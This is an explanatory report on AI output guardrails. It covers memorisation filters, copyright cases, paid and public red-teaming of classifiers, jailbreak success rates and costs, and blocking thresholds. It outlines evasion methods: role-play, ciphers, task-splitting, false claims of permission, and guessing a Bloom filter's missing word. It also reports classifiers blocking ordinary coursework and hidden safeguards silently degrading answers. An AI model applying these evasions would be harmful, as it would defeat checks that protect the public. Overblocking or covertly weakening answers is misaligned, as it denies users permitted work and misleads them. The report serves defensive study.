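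A filter that blocks ten-word matches with the training data won't stop a model from putting a real phone number in a new sentence, so personal details need a different approach. A bank could store its customers' account numbers as separate entries and block any answer that gives one to the wrong person. But it has no list of the strangers whose details were in the training data, so to protect them it depends on detectors that recognise the form of a phone number or an address.

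A developer could help without publishing its data by running a lookup service that returns only "match" or "no match". Giving away the Bloom filter itself would be riskier. A person who knew nine words of a private document could try every word in the dictionary as the tenth. With 30 bits per entry, usually only the correct word would match, and the person could recover the rest of the document in the same way. Even the lookup service would let authors check whether the developer had trained on their books, which a company facing copyright lawsuits may not want.

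### Whole books from commercial models

Developers have their own training data, so tests of their products show how much having it helps them block copied text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Eleven were under US copyright. The researchers chose most of the books because an earlier study had found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model with published weights, had memorised them heavily, so the results don't apply to an average book. As a control, they also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended. As expected, none of the models could continue it.

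To measure copying, they lined up each model's text with the book and found the stretches that matched exactly. They joined stretches separated by no more than two words and discarded any result with fewer than 20 matching words. Then they joined what remained across gaps of up to ten words and kept only passages with at least 100 matching words. The final score is

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the passages kept / words in the book.

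This comparison tolerates small changes much better than a ten-word filter. It would join the three exact stretches in the altered Austen sentence into one with 21 matching words, enough to be kept at the first cut. The sentence would be kept at the second cut only if the text around it matched too. But the method takes more computation than a lookup, and it needs the book itself, since a Bloom filter doesn't store the order of the text.

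The table shows the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost is for the main part of each run.

| Model | Jailbreak used | Share of the book copied | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

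Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts produced 10% of the book or less, and for one of the 13 books, *The Duchess War*, all four models failed at the start. Even the 4% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, and the model then refused to go beyond the first chapter. The researchers got further text from it with more effort, so it had memorised more than it produced before refusing. They warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they used different settings for each one.

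These models are old now, and the study doesn't measure how much current ones copy. It does show that in 2025, having the training data was not enough to stop models from copying it. Google had a guardrail against reciting copyrighted text, which stopped some early runs until the researchers found a way past it. They notified all four companies in September 2025, and three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Outsiders don't know how the companies' filters work, so copied text could have got through because it was slightly changed, because a filter covered too few books, or because no filter checked for matches.

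The study also found text that matching filters are not designed to catch. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 produced no passage long enough to count as copied, but it wrote new sentences about the same characters in the same scene. Copyright can cover more than exact wording, so a developer that blocked every near-verbatim copy might still have a legal problem.

### Lawsuits over song lyrics

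Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 for using their song lyrics. At the end of 2024, the two sides agreed that Anthropic would maintain its existing guardrails against copying these lyrics and apply them to future models, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024). If the publishers think the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic in writing. PPC Land's *Concord Music and Anthropic reach partial agreement in copyright infringement case* reports that the company must then investigate quickly and state in writing what it will do, or that it won't act. The publishers therefore act as outside testers, and they are well suited to this because they own the lyrics and can recognise a copy.

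The guardrails later helped the publishers' case. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the court had dismissed some of their claims earlier in 2025, partly because they hadn't shown that users had obtained lyrics or that Anthropic had reason to know about it. The publishers tried again, arguing that the guardrails analysed prompts and answers and so alerted Anthropic to copied lyrics. In October 2025 the court accepted that this could plausibly show knowledge of specific infringements, Loeb & Loeb reported. The ruling allowed the claim to continue but did not find that Anthropic knew. A court will probably ask a company that runs a matching filter what it learned from the matches.

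A filter can also help a developer in court. Ahmed and colleagues point out that judges in two other American cases found that training can be fair use, an exception to copyright, and noted that the writers who sued had no compelling evidence of copied outputs. The music publishers say they have such evidence. In March 2026 they asked the judge to rule that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied in April that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear in the answers, as PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports.

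The judge was still hearing arguments at the end of October 2026. On 21 October she appeared open to the fair-use defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. Those categories matter for guardrails because a matching filter can catch a whole verse but will miss a mash-up of fragments shorter than the sequences it checks for. In the publishers' second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed their claims on 4 November but allowed them to amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

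A German court has restricted what a model may contain as well as what it may output. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case over the lyrics of nine songs, brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* explains that the court found the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this memorisation was itself a copy under copyright law. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics both in the model and in its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

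Under that ruling, even a perfect output guardrail would not be enough, because the lyrics would still be in the weights. The court recognised that removing text from a trained model is difficult but left the problem to the developer. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers may need to combine filters with licences or retraining. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), OpenAI appealed in December 2025, and the appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the same court ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno. The Suno ruling is not final either.

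### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, requires less than the Munich court did. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) set out the final copyright rules in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Copyright Chapter*. Communia (2025), which campaigns for wider access to culture and knowledge, points out that this version no longer has a measure against memorisation in the model itself. Instead, signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content, and they choose the match length and acceptable error rate themselves. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms and give copyright holders a way to complain (Slaughter and May, *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI code*). The AI Act behind the code is binding, and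 the EU began to enforce the Act's rules for these models in August 2026.

The promise about safeguards covers only text from the training data, but chatbots can also copy text they fetch from the web. Google's Gemini, for example, can fetch news articles while it prepares an answer. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, concluded in a Hungarian web publisher's case against Google that fetching and reusing articles in this way can infringe press publishers' rights in some circumstances (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He advised the court not to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. The court still has to rule and doesn't have to follow his advice.

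A filter built from the training data would miss a copy of this morning's news. If the deployer's own software fetched the article, the deployer can catch the copy much more easily by comparing the answer with the article before sending the answer to the user.

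## Testing whether people can get around it

A guard model's benchmark score measures how it handles text collected before the test. If the guardrail blocks an attacker's request, she can keep trying new versions, and for some purposes she only has to succeed once. Developers therefore pay people to attack their safeguards, and the results depend heavily on how the developers set up the test.

### Setting up a test

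Sharma and colleagues published an unusually well-documented test of Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. Of the 800 people who applied, Anthropic invited 405 and counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 requests and set off the classifiers at least three times.

The testers received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for one jailbreak that would get all ten answered. Anthropic required all ten because an untrained person trying to build a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so a single lucky answer is little use. Results varied widely by question, with more than 30 reports containing a successful answer to the easiest but only four containing one to the hardest.

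The people running the test also have to decide what counts as an answer. Anthropic had models without refusal training answer the questions, and turned their answers into a marking scheme that listed the important details. Another model then marked the answers the testers had obtained. An answer counted if it scored at least half the average score of the unguarded answers.

The most successful testers mostly exploited weaknesses in this marking scheme rather than in the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it seemed harmless but still drew out many of the listed details, and others got very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful to a weapon-maker than their scores suggest. Graders can also make mistakes that hurt the attacker. In a later public challenge, Anthropic found that the grader, a Claude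 model, had refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one of the questions.

A test also needs effort, because a safeguard may have no known failures only because nobody has attacked it. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They calibrated the estimate with testers' self-reported hours, so it may be too high. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid $95,000 in total. It paid in full for answers with half the detail, so testers had no financial reason to look for anything better. A government or a criminal group might value a working attack at far more than $15,000.

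In other ways the testers had an easier task than a real attacker would. Anthropic told them how the system was built, and for most of the programme it told them which answers had passed and let them try again. Someone making a real weapon would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked.

The bank from the earlier examples could run a much simpler test by offering its staff a small prize for getting the chatbot to recommend a fund and having the compliance officer judge the results. It shouldn't copy Anthropic's requirement that one attack work on every question, though, because a single recommendation breaks the bank's rule.

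### The results in 2025

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports. But these results come from the over-strict prototype described earlier, which blocked too much ordinary traffic for any company to sell.

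The researchers used the best tester's six in ten to illustrate what the classifiers might prevent. Suppose a process has N steps, and an attacker gets a detailed answer for each step with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that he gets detailed answers for all of them is

0.6^N,

which is 0.6% for ten steps and about 0.004% for 20. The assumption of independence is generous to the defender. An attacker who fails on step seven can rephrase the question or look in a textbook, so he doesn't have to start again. Sharma and colleagues present their model, which also allows for partial answers, as an illustration and not an estimate.

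In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose classifiers covered chemical weapons. The challenge had eight levels, each a question. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, spending roughly 3,700 hours in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them found a universal jailbreak, and another found one that Anthropic considered borderline because it required feeding the model parts of the last answer. The four shared $55,000.

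The public found in one week, and in fewer hours, what the invited testers had not found in two months. The two tests covered different subjects and questions, so this doesn't prove that the public version was weaker. Still, the results show that a long run without failures is weak evidence that the next few thousand hours will go the same way.

Anthropic pointed out that its challenge was easier than a real attack because participants got an immediate grade and the classifiers stayed unchanged all week. In normal service, the company could have updated them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. Both points are fair, but a real attacker can also take longer than a week and has no reason to report what they find.

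### Comparing four designs

Anthropic later ran similar tests on the four designs described earlier, from separate classifiers for requests and answers to the final system with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's.

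| Design | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

The failure rates fall steadily down the table, but the ranges in the last column overlap a great deal because the counts are so small. The ranges treat failures as random events that occur at a constant rate. If the expected number of failures is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k is then

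P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Suppose the final system were no better than the oldest design. In 198,000 queries, the expected number of failures would be 13 × 198 / 695 ≈ 3.7, and the probability of seeing at most one would be

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12.

A result this good would therefore happen about one time in eight by luck alone. The evidence is better if we combine the three newer designs, which had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If all four designs were equally strong, the oldest would get 13 or more of the 21 failures only about 4% of the time. So the newer designs as a group are probably stronger than the oldest, but we can't rank them against each other from these counts.

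The conditions also changed between tests. The classifiers guarded different models, and for the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, gave testers sample questions with marking schemes, and paid less for attacks that worked on only some questions. The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort, because a tester who uses software to send thousands of slightly different prompts makes the failure rate look lower without making the system any safer.

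The most serious failures are the attacks that got the model to answer all eight questions. Testers found four of these in the oldest design, after an average of 27 hours each by their own account, and one in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none in the cascade. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks in the cascade that the 569,000 queries had missed, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

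In an estimated 1,736 hours, testers of the final system found one serious failure, after 30 hours, and no attack that got it to answer all eight questions. This is the best result of the four, but the same kind of programme earlier missed the cascade's universal jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

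### What evasion costs the attacker

Different attacks get past different safeguards. Many use role-play or an invented purpose to get the model to answer. These work against refusal training, and often against input filters, but they don't make the answer any harder for an output guardrail to recognise.

To get past the output guardrail, an attacker has to change the answer. She can have the model write in a cipher or replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, though exchange classifiers make such disguises harder. She can also divide the task into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers herself. A guardrail that judges one exchange at a time will miss this.

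Disguises have a price, because a model that has to work in code makes more mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks that scattered the request through a longer text and disguised the answer. They applied both to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%, and the margins above chance are

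- 74.2 − 25 = 49.2 points without an attack
- 32.3 − 25 = 7.3 points under the more damaging attack
- 49 − 25 = 24 points under the less damaging one.

One attack cut the model's performance above random guessing by about 85%, and the other cut it by about half. An attacker who can't check the chemistry would be following instructions full of errors. These errors protect against amateurs more than against experts, who can spot a wrong step and ask again.

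Cunningham and colleagues worry about the difference between the two attacks and expect that attackers can find disguises that reduce the model's performance even less. The protection may also shrink as models improve, since a stronger model can lose half its margin and still outperform an older model at full strength.

### Published prompts and new ones

Paying people for thousands of hours is expensive, so many guardrail makers instead test with a fixed list of known attacks, which makes it easy to compare two versions of a detector. Sharma and colleagues tested their improved classifiers for chemical weapons on a list of 5,681 attempted jailbreaks, built from techniques they had deliberately left out of the training examples. The guarded model blocked over 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers had evidently learned something about the forbidden subject that carried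 over to unfamiliar techniques.

But a prompt on a list doesn't change when the guardrail blocks it. On the full set of synthetic attacks, 4.4% succeeded. If an attacker made 50 attempts at one question, each with an independent 4.4% chance, the probability of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.044)^50 ≈ 0.89.

Real attempts aren't independent. Fifty similar attempts may all fail for the same reason, which lowers the chance that at least one gets through, while an attacker who learns from each block can raise it. Either way, a guardrail that blocks 95% of a list of attempts may delay a persistent person by only an afternoon.

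Another weakness of a published list is that guardrail makers can train on it, on purpose or by accident. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested whether this matters. He gave ten guard models 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 he wrote for the study. Most of the new prompts placed a request in a professional setting, such as a business negotiation or a research project. Qwen3Guard judged 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

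That gap exaggerates the problem because the two sets had different mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the published prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, and a lenient guard model gets harmless prompts right just by letting most prompts through. The last two columns of the table correct for this by counting only the prompts that a guard model should have flagged. Young doesn't give these figures, but they can be calculated from his totals. The ranges are needed because the totals don't show how each model judged the ten harmless new prompts.

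| Guard model | Published prompts judged correctly | New prompts judged correctly | Forbidden published prompts flagged | Forbidden new prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5 billion) | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

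For Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, the drop is real and very large. Nearly all of Llama Guard 3's apparent 26-point drop in Young's comparison comes from the mixture of prompts. It missed most forbidden prompts, both published and new. Granite Guardian 3.2 hardly changed either, so it did better than Qwen3Guard on the new prompts even though it scored far worse on the published ones. A buyer who relied on public benchmarks would have chosen the wrong product for this kind of attack.

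The reason for the drop is less clear. The makers may have trained on the published prompts, but Young says he can't prove this. The new prompts may also be harder, and some may not deserve blocking. One of his examples is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access). A security manager could ask this, and a guard model that lets it through has failed only if the policy forbids it.

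Young also tested the detectors on requests, not answers. If a businesslike request had fooled both the input filter and the model, an output guardrail could still have recognised the model's answer as harmful. His study therefore shows mainly that detectors can learn the style of known attacks instead of the forbidden subject. Access to the guarded model's training data wouldn't have fixed this, because although that data surely contains millions of business emails, nothing in it indicates which ones an attacker will imitate.

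The study also found that two guard models sometimes answered the forbidden request instead of judging it, one in 13.6% of its responses and the other in 11.1%. Young detected these cases automatically and checked only a sample by hand. A deployer can limit the damage by blocking whenever the guard model doesn't give a clear verdict, and by never showing the guard model's text to users.

Most lists also contain only single prompts, but a person can lead a model towards a forbidden answer over several messages. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) recommends that developers publish success rates for single prompts and longer conversations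 side by side. It also recommends manual review of any model for which the two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

### Which safeguard failed

Cisco's result describes whole chatbots. A forbidden answer means every active safeguard failed, but the result alone doesn't show how much the output guardrail contributed. A tester can measure this by switching the safeguards on one at a time.

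Sharma and colleagues did this with a random tenth of the prompts from their reward programme. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Safeguards switched on | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even without safeguards, most attacks failed, probably because testers had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers no longer contained much dangerous detail. Refusal training did little to stop people who were trying to get around it. The input classifier accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks, and the output classifier stopped about three quarters of those that remained.

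Tests of commercial filters produced different results. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* compared the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. The researchers used the same language model on each platform and set every filter to its strictest level. They sent 1,000 harmless requests and 123 jailbreaks from a public benchmark. Each jailbreak had worked on at least one model before. They finished in March 2025, so the filters have probably changed.

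With the input filters on, very little reached the output guardrails, so the fact that they blocked only two, one and zero of the 123 attacks doesn't show that they are useless. When the researchers switched the input filters off, the model's refusal training stopped 109 of the attacks on every platform, which left 14 for the output guardrail to catch.

| Platform | Harmless requests blocked by input filter, of 1,000 | Jailbreaks blocked by input filter, of 123 | Remaining attacks caught by output guardrail, of 14 |
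|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 112 | 13 |
| 3 | 131 | 114 | 8 |

The output guardrail on Platform 2 caught nearly everything, while those on Platforms 1 and 3 missed five or six of the 14. These numbers are too small to rank Platform 1 against Platform 3. The input filters differed more clearly. Platform 3 blocked only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but it blocked more than 20 times as many harmless requests, including 95 about mathematics.

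Refusal training stopped 89% of the attacks in Unit 42's test and hardly any in Anthropic's, most likely because the prompts were different. Unit 42 used published jailbreaks, which a developer could have trained its model to refuse, while Anthropic's testers wrote theirs for the system they were attacking. A deployer that tests its chatbot with a public list may therefore overestimate how well the output guardrail, or the model, will stop new attacks. Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, sells security products for AI, but the data don't obviously favor them, since the comparison covers only the platforms' own filters.

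### Hours and dollars

Testers eventually get past most safeguards, so some evaluators now measure how long it takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the report to December 2025 and says it draws on two years of testing.

An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that extracted answers about biological misuse from one system. Experts needed more than seven hours to do the same with a system released six months later, and they had to invent a new attack. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer. It also warns that an answer that breaks the rules isn't necessarily accurate or usable.

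These improvements didn't extend to every subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Institute researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed to bypass safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had focused their effort on biology. A deployer should therefore ask which subjects a model's strong safeguards cover, since a bank doesn't benefit from virology safeguards that take seven hours to bypass.

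Among the models the Institute compared, more capable ones were not noticeably harder to attack, and scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Greater capability can even help the attacker, for instance if the main model understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't. Upgrading the main model may therefore be enough to make a previously adequate output guardrail fail.

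In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI compares how much money an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The costs differed by more than a factor of 100. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to break. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

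A cost of $14,000 is a large improvement on ten minutes of an expert's time, but it is well under half of the top reward Anthropic has offered its own testers, and an organised criminal group could afford it. The figure also applies only to the attacks FAR.AI tried. Someone had already got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

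### What real attackers typed

Red-teamers are paid to devise ingenious attacks. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, described what criminals had actually written to AI models. Its researchers had collected prompt logs and other files from coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed these files online, and most had used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

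Talos found that most of the time, attackers simply claimed to have permission, saying that they owned the equipment or were taking part in a hacking competition or a reward programme for finding flaws. It found no sophisticated encoding. Some attackers divided a risky project across several sessions and files, and one group built a platform that described its actions with neutral verbs. One attacker who met resistance from a model switched to another with no safeguards.

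In one case, a person with little programming knowledge said he wanted to test his home network's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic. The model wrote the tools and began to object only when the conversation showed that he was connecting large numbers of other people's Android televisions. By then he had working software. In another, a model warned a bulk mailer that his messages were close to phishing, then withdrew the objection after he claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were his former users.

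Talos calls this a failure of guardrails, but it uses the word for any safeguard. The logs mostly show models agreeing to help, which is a failure of refusal training. They don't show whether an output guardrail was checking the answers, or what it was supposed to block. The sample is also skewed toward careless people, because it comes from logs left on the open internet. More careful attackers may use cleverer methods that Talos never saw.

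An output guardrail would have had difficulty with many of these requests anyway. A program that tests a server for weaknesses is the same text whether the user owns the server or plans to break into it. Neither a better classifier nor the model's training data can show who owns the server, so the deployer would have to check, for example by asking the user to place a file on it before the model will scan it. Similarly, a bank can check a customer's claim to be a licensed financial adviser by looking her up in the regulator's register.

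## Setting how much to block, and changing it after a bypass

Few chatbots check who their users are, so most guardrails can use only the text to decide what to block. Any threshold the deployer sets will let some harmful answers through and wrongly block others.

### What a stricter setting costs

Kumar and colleagues call this the no-free-lunch hypothesis. They argue that a guardrail can let less harm through only by blocking more harmless text, making answers less useful or keeping users waiting longer. In 2025 they tested ten guardrails and four general-purpose language models instructed to act as judges. Each judge worked from short instructions, detailed ones that defined every forbidden category, or detailed ones that also required step-by-step reasoning. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which makes two of the ten guardrails.

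They published F1 scores, which hide the two kinds of error. But if a test set contains only harmless questions, F1 depends only on the share r that the detector lets through:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r), so r = F1 / (2 − F1).

If the set contains only attacks, r is the share that the detector catches. The table applies this to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on one set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and one set of attacks. This assumes that every question in the first set is harmless and every question in the second is an attack.

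| Instructions to the judge | Harmless questions blocked | Attacks caught | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7% | 86% | 0.4–0.6 seconds |
| Detailed | 8% | 94% | 0.4–0.6 seconds |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 30% | 97% | 1.8–1.9 seconds |

With the detailed instructions, the judge caught many more attacks and blocked hardly any more harmless questions. When it also reasoned before answering, it caught a few more attacks, but it blocked nearly four times as many harmless questions and took at least three times as long. A deployer with a vague policy can therefore often reduce one kind of error with little increase in the other by making the policy more detailed. It faces the full trade-off only after it has made all such improvements.

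Two commercial filters erred in opposite directions. By the same calculation, Microsoft's Azure filter passed every harmless question in the first set but caught less than 1% of the attacks in the second. Amazon's Bedrock filter caught about 86% of those attacks but blocked about 94% of a popular collection of harmless chatbot instructions.

How strict to be depends on what each error costs. Suppose a detector estimates that an answer breaks the policy with probability p. Blocking an allowed answer costs B, and letting a forbidden one through costs M. Blocking is cheaper on average when

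(1 − p) × B < p × M, which means p > B / (B + M).

If the bank thinks missing a fund recommendation is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking an answer, it should block whenever p is above 1%. If a company thinks missing an answer about biological weapons is a million times as bad as a wrong block, its threshold is about one in a million. Nobody has enough real examples to check whether a classifier can estimate such a small probability, so in practice the company has to block a wide range of answers related to the subject.

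A fallback makes it easier to justify blocking more, because an answer from a weaker model is usually better than none. If it makes a wrong block a tenth as harmful, the bank's blocking threshold drops from 1% to about 0.1%.

### Safety margins

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It calls this extra blocking a safety margin. The bank could add a similar margin by blocking every answer that names a fund, including one that only states the fund's fees.

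The margin also protects against some attacks, because a jailbreak that disguises a request just well enough to pass the classifier may still reach only the harmless material in the margin. Anthropic considers such a jailbreak minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, is worse, and a universal jailbreak is the worst.

A designer who can't list every dangerous question about viruses can block virology as a whole, and she doesn't need the training data to do it. This margin partly makes up for poor prediction, but it protects only against harms close to a subject she has already thought of. For example, a margin around weapons or hacking would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o.

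### Fable 5 at launch

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

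The biology block covered almost the whole subject because Anthropic no longer trusted a narrow one. Its earlier classifiers had blocked a small selection of questions about biological weapons. But in one test, its newest models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill might help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic learned that the models could do this from the experiment, even though it already had their training data.

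Anthropic chose to release the model and accepted that this would frustrate biologists. It later explained that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

Outside testers soon counted how often Fable 5's classifiers blocked questions by mistake. For the *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, they took 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, but Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43.

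| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The classifiers clearly blocked ordinary coursework, including a question about natural selection in giraffes. The samples are small, so the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten.

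*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how professional evaluators ran into the same blocks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when Vals AI, a testing company, counted every block as a failure. If Fable 5 got about 93% of the unblocked questions right, the classifiers blocked about 40% of all the questions. They blocked about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks.

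These rates are far above 5% because Anthropic's 5% is an average over all sessions, and many users never ask about science or security. People who do could find the model hard to use. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine incident response and forensics work to Opus 4.8.

### Safeguards that users couldn't see

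Anthropic told users when the biology or cybersecurity classifiers had sent a request to another model. But Fable 5 also launched with hidden safeguards against its use in developing advanced language models. According to Fortune (2026), an AI researcher who used it to build a model would get a less capable model than Fable 5 without being told. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that a company worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it.

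In a 10 June statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, a day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make these fallbacks visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". It had hidden the safeguards because people can probe visible ones, which therefore have to be more robust and take longer to build. Hidden safeguards can also be narrower, with very few false positives. Fortune (2026) reported the company's warning that users might now get more false positives.

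Hiding a block makes an attacker's work harder because she can't tell which version of her prompt got through. But it also keeps honest users from noticing when they are blocked by mistake. A researcher who receives a poor answer may conclude that the model is bad at the task instead of rephrasing the question or complaining. Anthropic would then have had fewer complaints to learn from, and outsiders would have struggled to check its claim about false positives.

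### The Amazon report

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

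On 12 June the government demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the model. That afternoon the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

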